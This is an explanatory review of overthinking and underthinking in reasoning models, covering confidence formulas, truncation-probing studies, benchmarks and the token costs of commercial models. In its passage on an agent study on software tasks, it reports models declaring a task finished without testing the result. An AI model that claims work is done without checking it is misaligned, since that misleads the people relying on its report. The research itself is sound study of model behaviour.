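# Overthinking and underthinking in reasoning models, and token confidence as a signal for steering them

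## How reasoning models think in text, and how their confidence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach widely known, and it brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words, and its length is only loosely related to the question's difficulty. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that length often depends more on how similar the problem is to the training data.

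This leads to two failures. In overthinking, the model keeps working after it reaches the right answer, which wastes computing time and sometimes makes the answer wrong. In underthinking, it stops or switches to another approach before it has reasoned enough. *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu et al., 2026) argues that methods for reducing overthinking tend to cause underthinking, because they cut useful reasoning along with redundant reasoning. A better method would need a signal that shows which failure is happening while the model is still generating text. One candidate is the model's confidence in the text it is producing, which it already computes.

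### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models read and write in tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each position the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

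Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. A decoder picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these same scores, the leading token has a probability of 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2. A greedy decoder always takes the leading token. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so separate runs of the same model on the same question, called trajectories, can produce different chains of thought.

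A chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens. It is useful because each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so later computation can use the intermediate results already written. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning models do about as much computation per token as the base models they were built from, and that the gains come from the longer text. Special markers usually separate the reasoning from the final answer. An experimenter can insert the closing marker early to make the model answer immediately, and many of the experiments on overthinking rely on these trial answers.

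### Why training produces long chains

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes one version of this training. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. It received a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning between the markers, but the reasoning itself was not graded. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward with the average for the 16, and made the tokens of better outputs more likely and those of worse outputs less likely.

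During this training, Pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly with one sampled answer per question, and researchers usually average it over several samples to reduce noise. The outputs also grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, but its use jumped after about 8,000 steps.

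Part of the explanation is that when only the final answer counts, a trajectory that catches its own mistake earns a reward it would otherwise have missed, so training strengthens the words that began the check. But training can reinforce a check only if the model produces one. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach a target of 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Alibaba's Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and Meta's Llama model about 30%.

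From the start, the Qwen model had systematically checked intermediate results (verification) and abandoned approaches that failed (backtracking). The Llama model had mostly lacked these behaviors. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained them, it caught up, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so extra length alone does not explain the gain.

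Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another reason for long chains: a bias in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO divides each output's contribution by the output's length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer is ten times smaller in a 1,000-token output than in a 100-token one. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones. Removing the division stopped wrong outputs from growing ever longer and did not reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found "wait" and similar phrases in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning, and more self-reflection in the trained model did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. So some of the checking in a long chain is a useful skill and some may be a by-product of the training formula, but both kinds use the same words.

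DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 training examples. These "R1-Distill" models write in the same style. They are free to download and take little compute to run, and much of the research on overthinking uses them.

### Overthinking and the two senses of underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Suppose a model is asked for 17 + 25. It adds the digits and gets 42, then recomputes the sum as 20 + 22, counts up from 25, and answers 42. The two extra checks only waste tokens. If the model miscounts during the last check and answers 43, overthinking has also made the answer wrong.

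Underthinking has two senses. In premature commitment, the model settles on an answer before it has reasoned enough. For example, a model asked for 3 + 4 × 5 might add first, get 7 × 5 = 35, and stop without checking the order of operations, which gives 23. In premature switching, the model drops a promising line of thought before working it out. A model asked for 18 × 15 might start with 18 × 10 = 180, then switch to 20 × 15 = 300 before adding the remaining 90. It might then guess 280 without subtracting 30 from 300, although finishing either calculation would have given 270.

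Researchers use "underthinking" for both premature commitment to a reasoning path and premature switching between paths. Premature commitment calls for more exploration and premature switching for less, so it matters which sense a paper uses. Li and colleagues use the word for premature commitment and treat frequent switching as a sign of overthinking, whereas other researchers call frequent switching underthinking.

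Li and colleagues also give a formal definition. They divide the chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and consider the trial answer $d_s$ that the model would give if forced to stop after step $s$. The "stability index" is the first step from which the trial answer is correct and stays the same to the end:

$$s^\star = \min\{\, s : d_{s'} = d_s \text{ for all } s' \ge s, \text{ and } d_s \text{ is correct} \,\}$$

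A trajectory may overthink if it continues past $s^\star$. This test is narrower than the plain-language definition because it covers wasted reasoning but misses harmful reasoning, such as the run that reached 42 and ended on 43, which has no stability index. A trajectory underthinks if it stops on a wrong answer when further steps would have brought a right one. The model never wrote those steps, so an experimenter can check for underthinking only by making the model continue. Most importantly, both tests require the correct answer, which isn't available while a model is working on a real question, so researchers want a stand-in such as confidence.

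### Three formulas for token confidence

Token confidence describes how concentrated the next-token distribution is. The simplest measure is the probability of the most likely token:

$$p^{\max}_t = \max_v \, p(v \mid \text{text before position } t)$$

The confidence at a position does not depend on which token the decoder draws, even if that token is unlikely.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

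$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence.

The third measure is self-certainty. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined it over the whole vocabulary, as the distance between the model's distribution and a perfectly even one. Later work often keeps only the $K$ most likely tokens, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Deep Think with Confidence*:

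$$SC_K = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

At first sight this formula runs the wrong way. A negative log probability is large when the probability is small, yet a large average is supposed to mean high confidence. The reason is that the $K$ tokens share a limited total. When the leading token takes nearly everything, very little is left for the others, and each of them contributes a large number: a token with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9. The leading token's own contribution shrinks, but it cannot fall below zero. An even split of the same total gives the lowest possible average. (The argument assumes that the $K$ tokens hold nearly all the probability between them. If the distribution were flat over the entire vocabulary, the top 20 tokens would all be tiny and the formula would misleadingly return a high value.)

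The table applies the three measures to the four-token example of Hydari and Iqbal, with natural logarithms, and adds two further distributions for comparison.

| Distribution over four tokens | Highest probability | Entropy | Self-certainty (K = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.250 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.96 | 1.99 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.48 | 3.22 |
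| Two tokens at 0.499, two at 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.71 | 3.80 |

The measures agree in the first four rows but not in the last, where the distribution is evenly divided between two continuations. The highest probability and the entropy both indicate less certainty than in the row above, but self-certainty indicates more, because the two unlikely tokens dominate the average. Results for one measure therefore may not hold for another. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the measures on the same outputs and found that their predictive value varies with the measure, the model and what is being predicted.

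Most tokens in a chain of thought are close to certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated on AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most certain tokens were often word endings and pieces of formulas. The least certain included "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can branch. Lowering the temperature only at the uncertain tokens hurt scores far more than lowering it only at the others, which suggests that variety at those points helps the model solve problems.

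*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens, where the model is uncertain what to write next, serve to plan the solution. Many of the rest reflect a choice between phrasings that doesn't change the argument.

### Confidence over a step

Single tokens are too noisy to steer by, so Li and colleagues average over a step. Their stepwise confidence is the geometric mean of the highest probabilities at the step's $n$ token positions:

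$$c_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p^{\max}_t\right)$$

For a step of three tokens with top probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its cube root, about 0.71. The ordinary average is 0.73. The geometric mean gives more weight to low values, and the gap widens as they get lower. For 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.37 and the ordinary average is 0.68.

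This effect is weaker in longer steps. If 39 tokens in a 40-token step have a top probability of 1 and the other has a top probability of 0.3, stepwise confidence is still 0.97. Since most tokens are nearly certain, small differences near the top of the scale can matter, and a long step can have high confidence even if it contains a point where the reasoning could have gone another way.

The second quantity is confidence variance, which describes how much stepwise confidence has moved over the last few steps. With a window of $w$ steps and an average confidence $\bar{c}$ within it,

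$$v_s = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=s-w+1}^{s} (c_j - \bar{c})^2$$

At the start of a chain, the window holds only the steps written so far, and with a single step the variance is zero. Two adjacent steps with confidence 0.90 and 0.60 average 0.75, and each is 0.15 away from that average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance is zero both for two steps at 0.60 and for two steps at 0.99, so it has to be read together with the confidence level. Li and colleagues interpret high variance as switching between paths, and steadily high confidence with low variance as premature commitment. These interpretations are empirical claims about how models behave and don't follow from the formulas alone.

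### Token probability, stated confidence and calibration

"Confidence" can also mean the confidence a model states, in words or as a percentage, when asked. This verbal confidence is about the answer, while token probability is only about the next piece of text. For example, a model that has miscalculated 17 × 6 as 112 may copy "112" into its next line with a probability close to 1, because the copy is predictable even though the product is wrong.

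Calibration is the degree to which either kind of confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If a model states 95% confidence for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect, but it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

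*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared the verbal confidence of six reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for the R1-Distill model of the same size. Both models answered about 72% of the questions correctly, so higher accuracy does not explain the difference in calibration.

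To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level at that point. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the chain went on, while non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. When they removed the detours and second thoughts from the R1-Distill model's chains, keeping only the steps that led to the answer, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, with accuracy unchanged. This is some evidence that text that looks redundant can still carry information about how far to trust the answer.

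Forcing the models to reason longer did not reliably improve calibration further, and the R1-Distill model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. The main experiments used open models of about 32 billion parameters. The advantage of reasoning models grew with size, but the study does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Most research on token confidence has the same limitation, because measuring it requires a model's internal probabilities, which companies usually do not provide for proprietary models.

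### Hidden states and steering vectors

Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, represents the text up to that point. The hidden state at the last layer produces the scores for the next token. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states during generation to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. To find one, they commonly average the hidden states from passages that show some behaviour, then subtract the average from a comparison set. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for backtracking and for expressions of uncertainty in three R1-Distill models. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the behaviour more frequent and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. They measured how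 often the behaviour occurred, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers got better. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, steering too strongly can make a model revert to its original behaviour.

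## Measuring overthinking: from "2 + 3" to cutting a chain of thought at every step

Researchers measure overthinking by finding the point in a chain of thought where more reasoning stops helping. The earliest study looked for where the model first wrote the right answer. A newer method stops the model at many points in the same chain and checks what it would answer at each one.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

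In December 2024, three months after OpenAI released o1, Chen, Xu and colleagues gave several models the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*). The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was right. In the others, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and repeated it in binary and in Roman numerals.

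The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real test questions. They defined a solution as any part of the response that contains an explicit answer, and used another language model to mark where each one began and ended. They studied QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. The hardest set was MATH500, which has 500 high-school competition problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. Its responses still got longer as problems got harder, because each solution took more tokens.

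Chen and colleagues turned these observations into two metrics. Outcome efficiency is the share of tokens that the model had written when it first reached the right answer, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$E_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i \, \frac{F_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the total number of tokens in response $i$, and $F_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $r_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. For the 2 + 3 example, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

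The second metric, process efficiency, allows for the possibility that solving a problem in several ways has some value even when the first answer was right:

$$E_{\text{process}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{D_i}{T_i}$$

$D_i$ is the number of tokens in solutions that use a new approach. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, sorted QwQ's 13 solutions to 2 + 3 by approach into seven groups. The first solution in each group took 323 tokens in total, which gives a process efficiency of 36%. Across the three problem sets, the two reasoning models had outcome efficiencies of 42% to 52% and process efficiencies of 62% to 71%.

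These figures suggest that half of a typical response is unnecessary, but the second solution seems to help. The researchers fine-tuned QwQ on shortened versions of its own responses. When the training examples stopped at the first correct solution, the average MATH500 response shrank from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When the examples kept one more correct solution, responses averaged 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. That is only nine more problems solved out of 500, but since the second solution often just repeats the first one's method as a check, it is some evidence that checking helps.

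Outcome efficiency has three weaknesses. It mixes waste with accuracy, since a response with no right answer scores zero however short it is. It counts only answers that the model writes out, although the model may be able to answer correctly long before it writes one. It also doesn't penalize replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so a response that reaches 5, keeps going and ends on 6 gets the same score as one that ends on 5.

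### Cutting one chain at many points

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoid these problems with what they call step-wise truncation probing. They split one complete chain of thought at its blank lines, then merge short neighbouring pieces until the steps average about 256 tokens. At each boundary, they keep the text up to that point and collect 16 trial answers. The share of correct answers is the accuracy at that point. They also test the model with no reasoning and with the full chain.

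The reasoning stays fixed and only the final answers vary, so the procedure shows how accuracy changes along a single chain. Comparing short and long chains from separate runs would be less informative, since a chain may be long only because the model was struggling.

Let $L(k)$ be the number of thinking tokens in the first $k$ steps and $P(k)$ the accuracy there, with $n$ steps in the full chain. Write $P_{\max}$ for the highest accuracy at any point on the chain. The reference point is the first one that reaches it:

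$$k^* = \min\{\, k : P(k) = P_{\max} \,\}$$

The Overthinking Ratio is the share of thinking tokens that come after this point, and Accuracy Degradation is the accuracy lost between this point and the end:

$$OR = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)} \qquad AD = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

Suppose a chain of 4,000 tokens gives these results:

| Thinking tokens kept | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
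| Share of right answers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The model first reaches its highest accuracy, 0.9, at 1,000 tokens. The Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 1,000/4,000, or 75%. The Accuracy Degradation is 0.9 − 0.8, or 10 percentage points.

Unlike the stability index of Li and colleagues, this measure does not require the model to stay right until the end, so it can detect harmful overthinking. It also assigns a reference point to every chain, even one in which the model is never right. Accuracy is then zero throughout, so the earliest maximum is at the very start and the Overthinking Ratio is 100%. The ratio is also 100% for a question that the model always gets right without thinking. The tokens are wasted in both cases, but the ratio does not distinguish questions that are too hard for the model from those too easy to need any reasoning.

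### Waste and harm are different problems

Guan and colleagues tested six open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models, and the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 963 test questions were 90 AIME problems, the 500 problems of MATH500, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote 16 chains of thought per question, for a total of 92,448.

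On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and continuing to the end lowered accuracy by 9.03 percentage points. The averages weight each model and each group of questions equally.

| Questions | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) | Accuracy with no thinking | Accuracy with full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.88 | 13.1% | 67.2% |
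| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 | 69.1% | 94.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 | 37.0% | 63.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 | 25.8% | 62.1% |

The last two columns show that reasoning is very useful overall, raising accuracy fivefold on AIME. But a model can get all of the benefit from its first few thousand tokens.

The table also shows that more waste does not mean more harm. MATH500 has the most waste and the least harm, because the models usually find the right answer early and keep it. GPQA has a much smaller ratio but loses 17 points. Across the 24 combinations of model and question group, the two measures had a weak negative correlation of −0.33. A method that saves many tokens on MATH500 may therefore have little effect on accuracy, and its success there is weak evidence that it would prevent the losses on GPQA.

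Within a chain, early steps raised accuracy more often than they lowered it. Most later steps left it unchanged. Of the later steps that did change it, a larger share lowered it than among the early steps, and in some stretches more steps lowered it than raised it.

Chains from the same model on the same question also differed greatly. On average, two of the 16 chains differed by 20 percentage points in Overthinking Ratio and 10 in Accuracy Degradation. The best place to stop therefore depends on how the particular chain develops, and even perfect knowledge of the question's difficulty would not reveal it. This is a reason to look for a signal in the chain itself.

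### How much of the effect is measurement error

Both measures are too large because they depend on picking the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 22 stopping points, about the number in an average GPQA chain. The reasoning neither helps nor hurts, so the true loss is zero. But with 16 answers per point, some points will look better by luck, and the best of the 22 will have a measured accuracy of about 73% on average. The measured loss would then be about 23 percentage points, and more than half of the tokens would come after the maximum.

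Real chains are less vulnerable than this. When a model's answer is nearly settled, all 16 answers tend to agree, so chance has little effect. Later steps mostly leave accuracy unchanged, which suggests that this is common. If the model instead had a 50% chance of being right, two sets of 16 answers would have the same accuracy only about one time in seven.

The appendix to the study shows that some inflation remains. Guan and colleagues recalculated the results using only some of the 16 answers at each point:

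| Answers per stopping point | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) | Same reference point as with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 | 52% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 | 70% |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 | 85% |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 | 100% |

Both measures fall as the number of answers grows, and neither has levelled off at 16. According to the study, 16 answers may not be enough to find the true maximum. If the inflation in the accuracy loss shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, as sampling error usually does, extrapolating from these figures gives a loss of about 7 points with unlimited answers. The ratio is harder to extrapolate because a tiny improvement late in the chain moves the reference point as far as a large one would, so more precise measurements could keep moving that point later.

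The published 95% interval for the accuracy loss, 8.4 to 9.7 points, doesn't cover this problem because it accounts for variation in the questions and chains but treats the 16 answers at each point as fixed. The inflation may also explain part of the contrast between MATH500 and GPQA, since chance affects the measurements more when accuracy is 63% than when it is 95%. But it probably doesn't explain all of the overthinking, because the measured loss fell by only two points when the number of answers quadrupled.

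### Three ideal ways to stop

Guan and colleagues next asked how much a perfect stopping method could gain, and compared three strategies. Dynamic routing decides before generation whether the model should think about a question at all. A fixed budget limits thinking tokens in advance, and the limit can differ between questions. Early exit monitors the chain as the model writes it and can stop each chain at a different point.

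For each strategy they calculated the best accuracy available at every average token cost $B$:

$$F_C(B) = \max_{a \in S_C} \text{accuracy}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average tokens}(a) \le B$$

$S_C$ is the set of all stopping choices that strategy $C$ allows. Plotting $F_C$ against $B$ gives a Pareto frontier, a curve of the best trade-offs between accuracy and compute.

The order of the three frontiers follows from the freedom that each strategy allows. A budget can imitate any routing decision, since a limit of zero means no thinking and a very high limit means full thinking. Early exit can in turn imitate any budget by stopping every chain for a question at the same limit. The sets of choices are nested:

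$$S_{\text{routing}} \subseteq S_{\text{budget}} \subseteq S_{\text{exit}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{\text{routing}}(B) \le F_{\text{budget}}(B) \le F_{\text{exit}}(B)$$

A larger set includes every option in the smaller one, so its best option cannot be worse. The experiment was needed only to measure the size of the gaps. Full thinking was 72.3% accurate in these tests.

| Ideal strategy | Share of tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Share of tokens needed for highest accuracy |
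|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The gap between fixed budgets and early exit shows the value of treating each chain separately, but these results assume a chooser that already knows the right answers. It can give up at once on questions the model will never solve, and stop when the model briefly happens to be right. The 81% ceiling is the full-thinking accuracy plus the measured 9-point loss, which is inflated, so the ceiling is too.

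To measure how close real methods come to these frontiers, the researchers built OTBench, a benchmark based on the recorded chains and their accuracy at every stopping point. They tested one published method for each strategy: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for budgets, and, for early exit, ThinkBrake, which compares the probability of ending the reasoning with that of continuing. All three fell well short. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to calculate each method's stopping signal, so it makes the methods look slightly better than they are. The researchers tested only one adapted method per strategy, so the results don't show how well the best available methods would do.

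### Easy and hard questions together

Cutting a chain short can show that a model reasoned too long, but not that it reasoned too little. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for both, using separate sets of questions. The easy set contains 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod, and 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard set contains 550 puzzles and other reasoning tasks and 60 competition problems. The researchers chose the 550 reasoning tasks so that a small thinking model outperforms a much larger non-thinking one. Failure on the hard set therefore mostly reflects too little reasoning, which is closer to premature commitment than to premature switching.

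On the easy questions, a right answer scores 1 if the model used no thinking tokens, and the score falls linearly to 0 at 1,000 tokens, so a right answer after 250 tokens scores 0.75. On the hard questions, only accuracy counts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays close to the lower one, so a model can't make up for failure on one set with success on the other.

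| Model | Thinking tokens, easy set | Accuracy, easy set | Score, easy set | Accuracy, hard set | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

o3 had the best overall score of the 33 models. The large difference between Qwen3 and GPT-OSS shows that heavy overthinking on easy questions is not a necessary price for doing well on hard ones. The cutoff at 1,000 tokens is arbitrary, however, and it largely determines how badly a model like Qwen3 scores.

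Some of the extra thinking seems to come from superficial features of a question. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 models used about 42 more thinking tokens for each added option. Questions with numerical answers also led to longer reasoning, even when they asked for a simple fact.

The benchmark partly supports Li and colleagues' claim that reducing overthinking tends to cause underthinking. The researchers tested six combinations of a model and a method for shortening its reasoning, and five lowered accuracy on hard questions. One method, L1, cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on easy questions from 1,588 tokens to 867, but accuracy on hard questions fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose whether to think. AdaptThink cut its thinking on easy questions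 by 82% and slightly raised its accuracy on hard ones, so the trade-off can be avoided.

A separate program that chose between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes also helped. It raised the average overall score from about 24 for either mode alone to 46.9, while a perfect choice of mode would have scored 61.2. The program had to sort very easy questions from very hard ones, which is simpler than routing the mixture that users send.

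### Do larger models overthink less?

The answer depends on whether overthinking means wasted tokens, lost accuracy or a failure to act. Guan and colleagues tested three R1-Distill-Qwen models trained in the same way, which makes them a fairly clean comparison of size:

| R1-Distill-Qwen model | Average thinking tokens | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
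| 7 billion parameters | 8,548 | 66.7% | 13.40 | 58.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 7,576 | 64.8% | 9.50 | 67.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 7,598 | 68.6% | 8.88 | 71.1% |

The share of wasted tokens shows no trend with model size. The harm is clearly greatest in the smallest model, but the two larger ones are too close to tell apart. The two Qwen3 models in the study fit the same pattern. The 30-billion-parameter model wasted a slightly larger share of its tokens than the 4-billion one (74.4% against 70.5%) but lost less accuracy (5.6 points against 9.1). Larger models may be better at keeping a right answer once they have it. The measurement error described above could also explain part of the difference, since it can have a larger effect in less accurate models.

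The Qwen3 family in OptimalThinkingBench covers a wider range of sizes. On the general questions in the easy set, average thinking length rose from about 750 tokens in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 950 in the 235-billion one, while accuracy stayed level from 8 billion upwards. The trend in length disappears when the simple mathematics problems are included. The five models then used between 1,373 and 1,632 tokens, and the 14-billion-parameter model used the fewest. On the hard questions, accuracy rose from 29.2% in the smallest model to 55.5% in the largest.

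An older study, *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025), found more overthinking in smaller models, but it measured something different: relying on internal reasoning when the model should have acted or waited for feedback. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and see the results, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Signs of overthinking included endless planning, issuing several dependent commands at once, and declaring a task finished without testing the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each record from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared its scores with those of four human experts on 20 records.

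Smaller models scored higher in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and conventional Qwen2.5 families, which were compared at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to understand their surroundings and fall back on their own reasoning, but they did not test this explanation. An agent can score high on this measure with a short chain of thought, so the result doesn't conflict with the flat Overthinking Ratios in the newer study.

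None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026. Truncation probing requires reading the chain of thought and restarting the model from any point in it, which is why the largest model in that study has only 32 billion parameters.

### Thinking time in commercial models

Outside researchers can usually see how many thinking tokens a commercial model used on a request, but not its full reasoning. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to study what models cost to use. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both answered correctly and by a similar method. Although Gemini's price per token was much lower, its answer cost 2.5 times as much. In the study's May 2026 revision, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use in 32% of comparisons between two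 models.

The amount of reasoning also varies when the same model repeats a problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each of 60 AIME problems six times. On average, the longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Token counts alone can't show how much of the longer runs was overthinking, since the model may have been correcting an early mistake. But the variation is consistent with the finding in open models that the amount of reasoning depends on the particular chain as well as on the question.

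This variation limits any method that sets a budget in advance. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of a request from the costs of similar questions, but their average error was only 23% smaller than that of guessing each model's average cost.

Effort settings let users influence how long a model reasons. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that effort and thinking are separate settings in requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request that specifies neither gets high effort and adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether and how much to think. Users who want no thinking have to turn it off. OpenAI's models also have several effort levels, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that all of GPT-5.6's levels have the same price per token, so higher effort costs more only when the model writes more.

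Researchers choose very different thinking settings even within one study. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared models on legal documents, using minimal thinking for Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning effort for OpenAI's Astra, medium effort with adaptive thinking for Claude Sonnet, and no thinking for Claude Haiku. A measurement of overthinking in a commercial model therefore applies only to the setting used.

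Lowering the reasoning effort saves money but does not necessarily reduce overthinking. In the 2025 agent study, o1 solved 29.1% of the software problems at high effort for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort for $400. Its average overthinking score was slightly higher at low effort, 2.8 against 2.4. Cuadron and colleagues got a better trade-off by running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which solved 27.3% of the problems for $800.

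## Underthinking as switching ideas too soon

A model can fail on a hard problem because it abandons a good early idea before working it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2025) named this premature switching "underthinking". Several of its authors had also worked on the study of 2 + 3.

### Splitting a chain into thoughts

Wang and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and AIME problems. They divided each response into thoughts, each a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach. To do this, they read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in each response and classify whether each one began a new approach or was only a habit of style.

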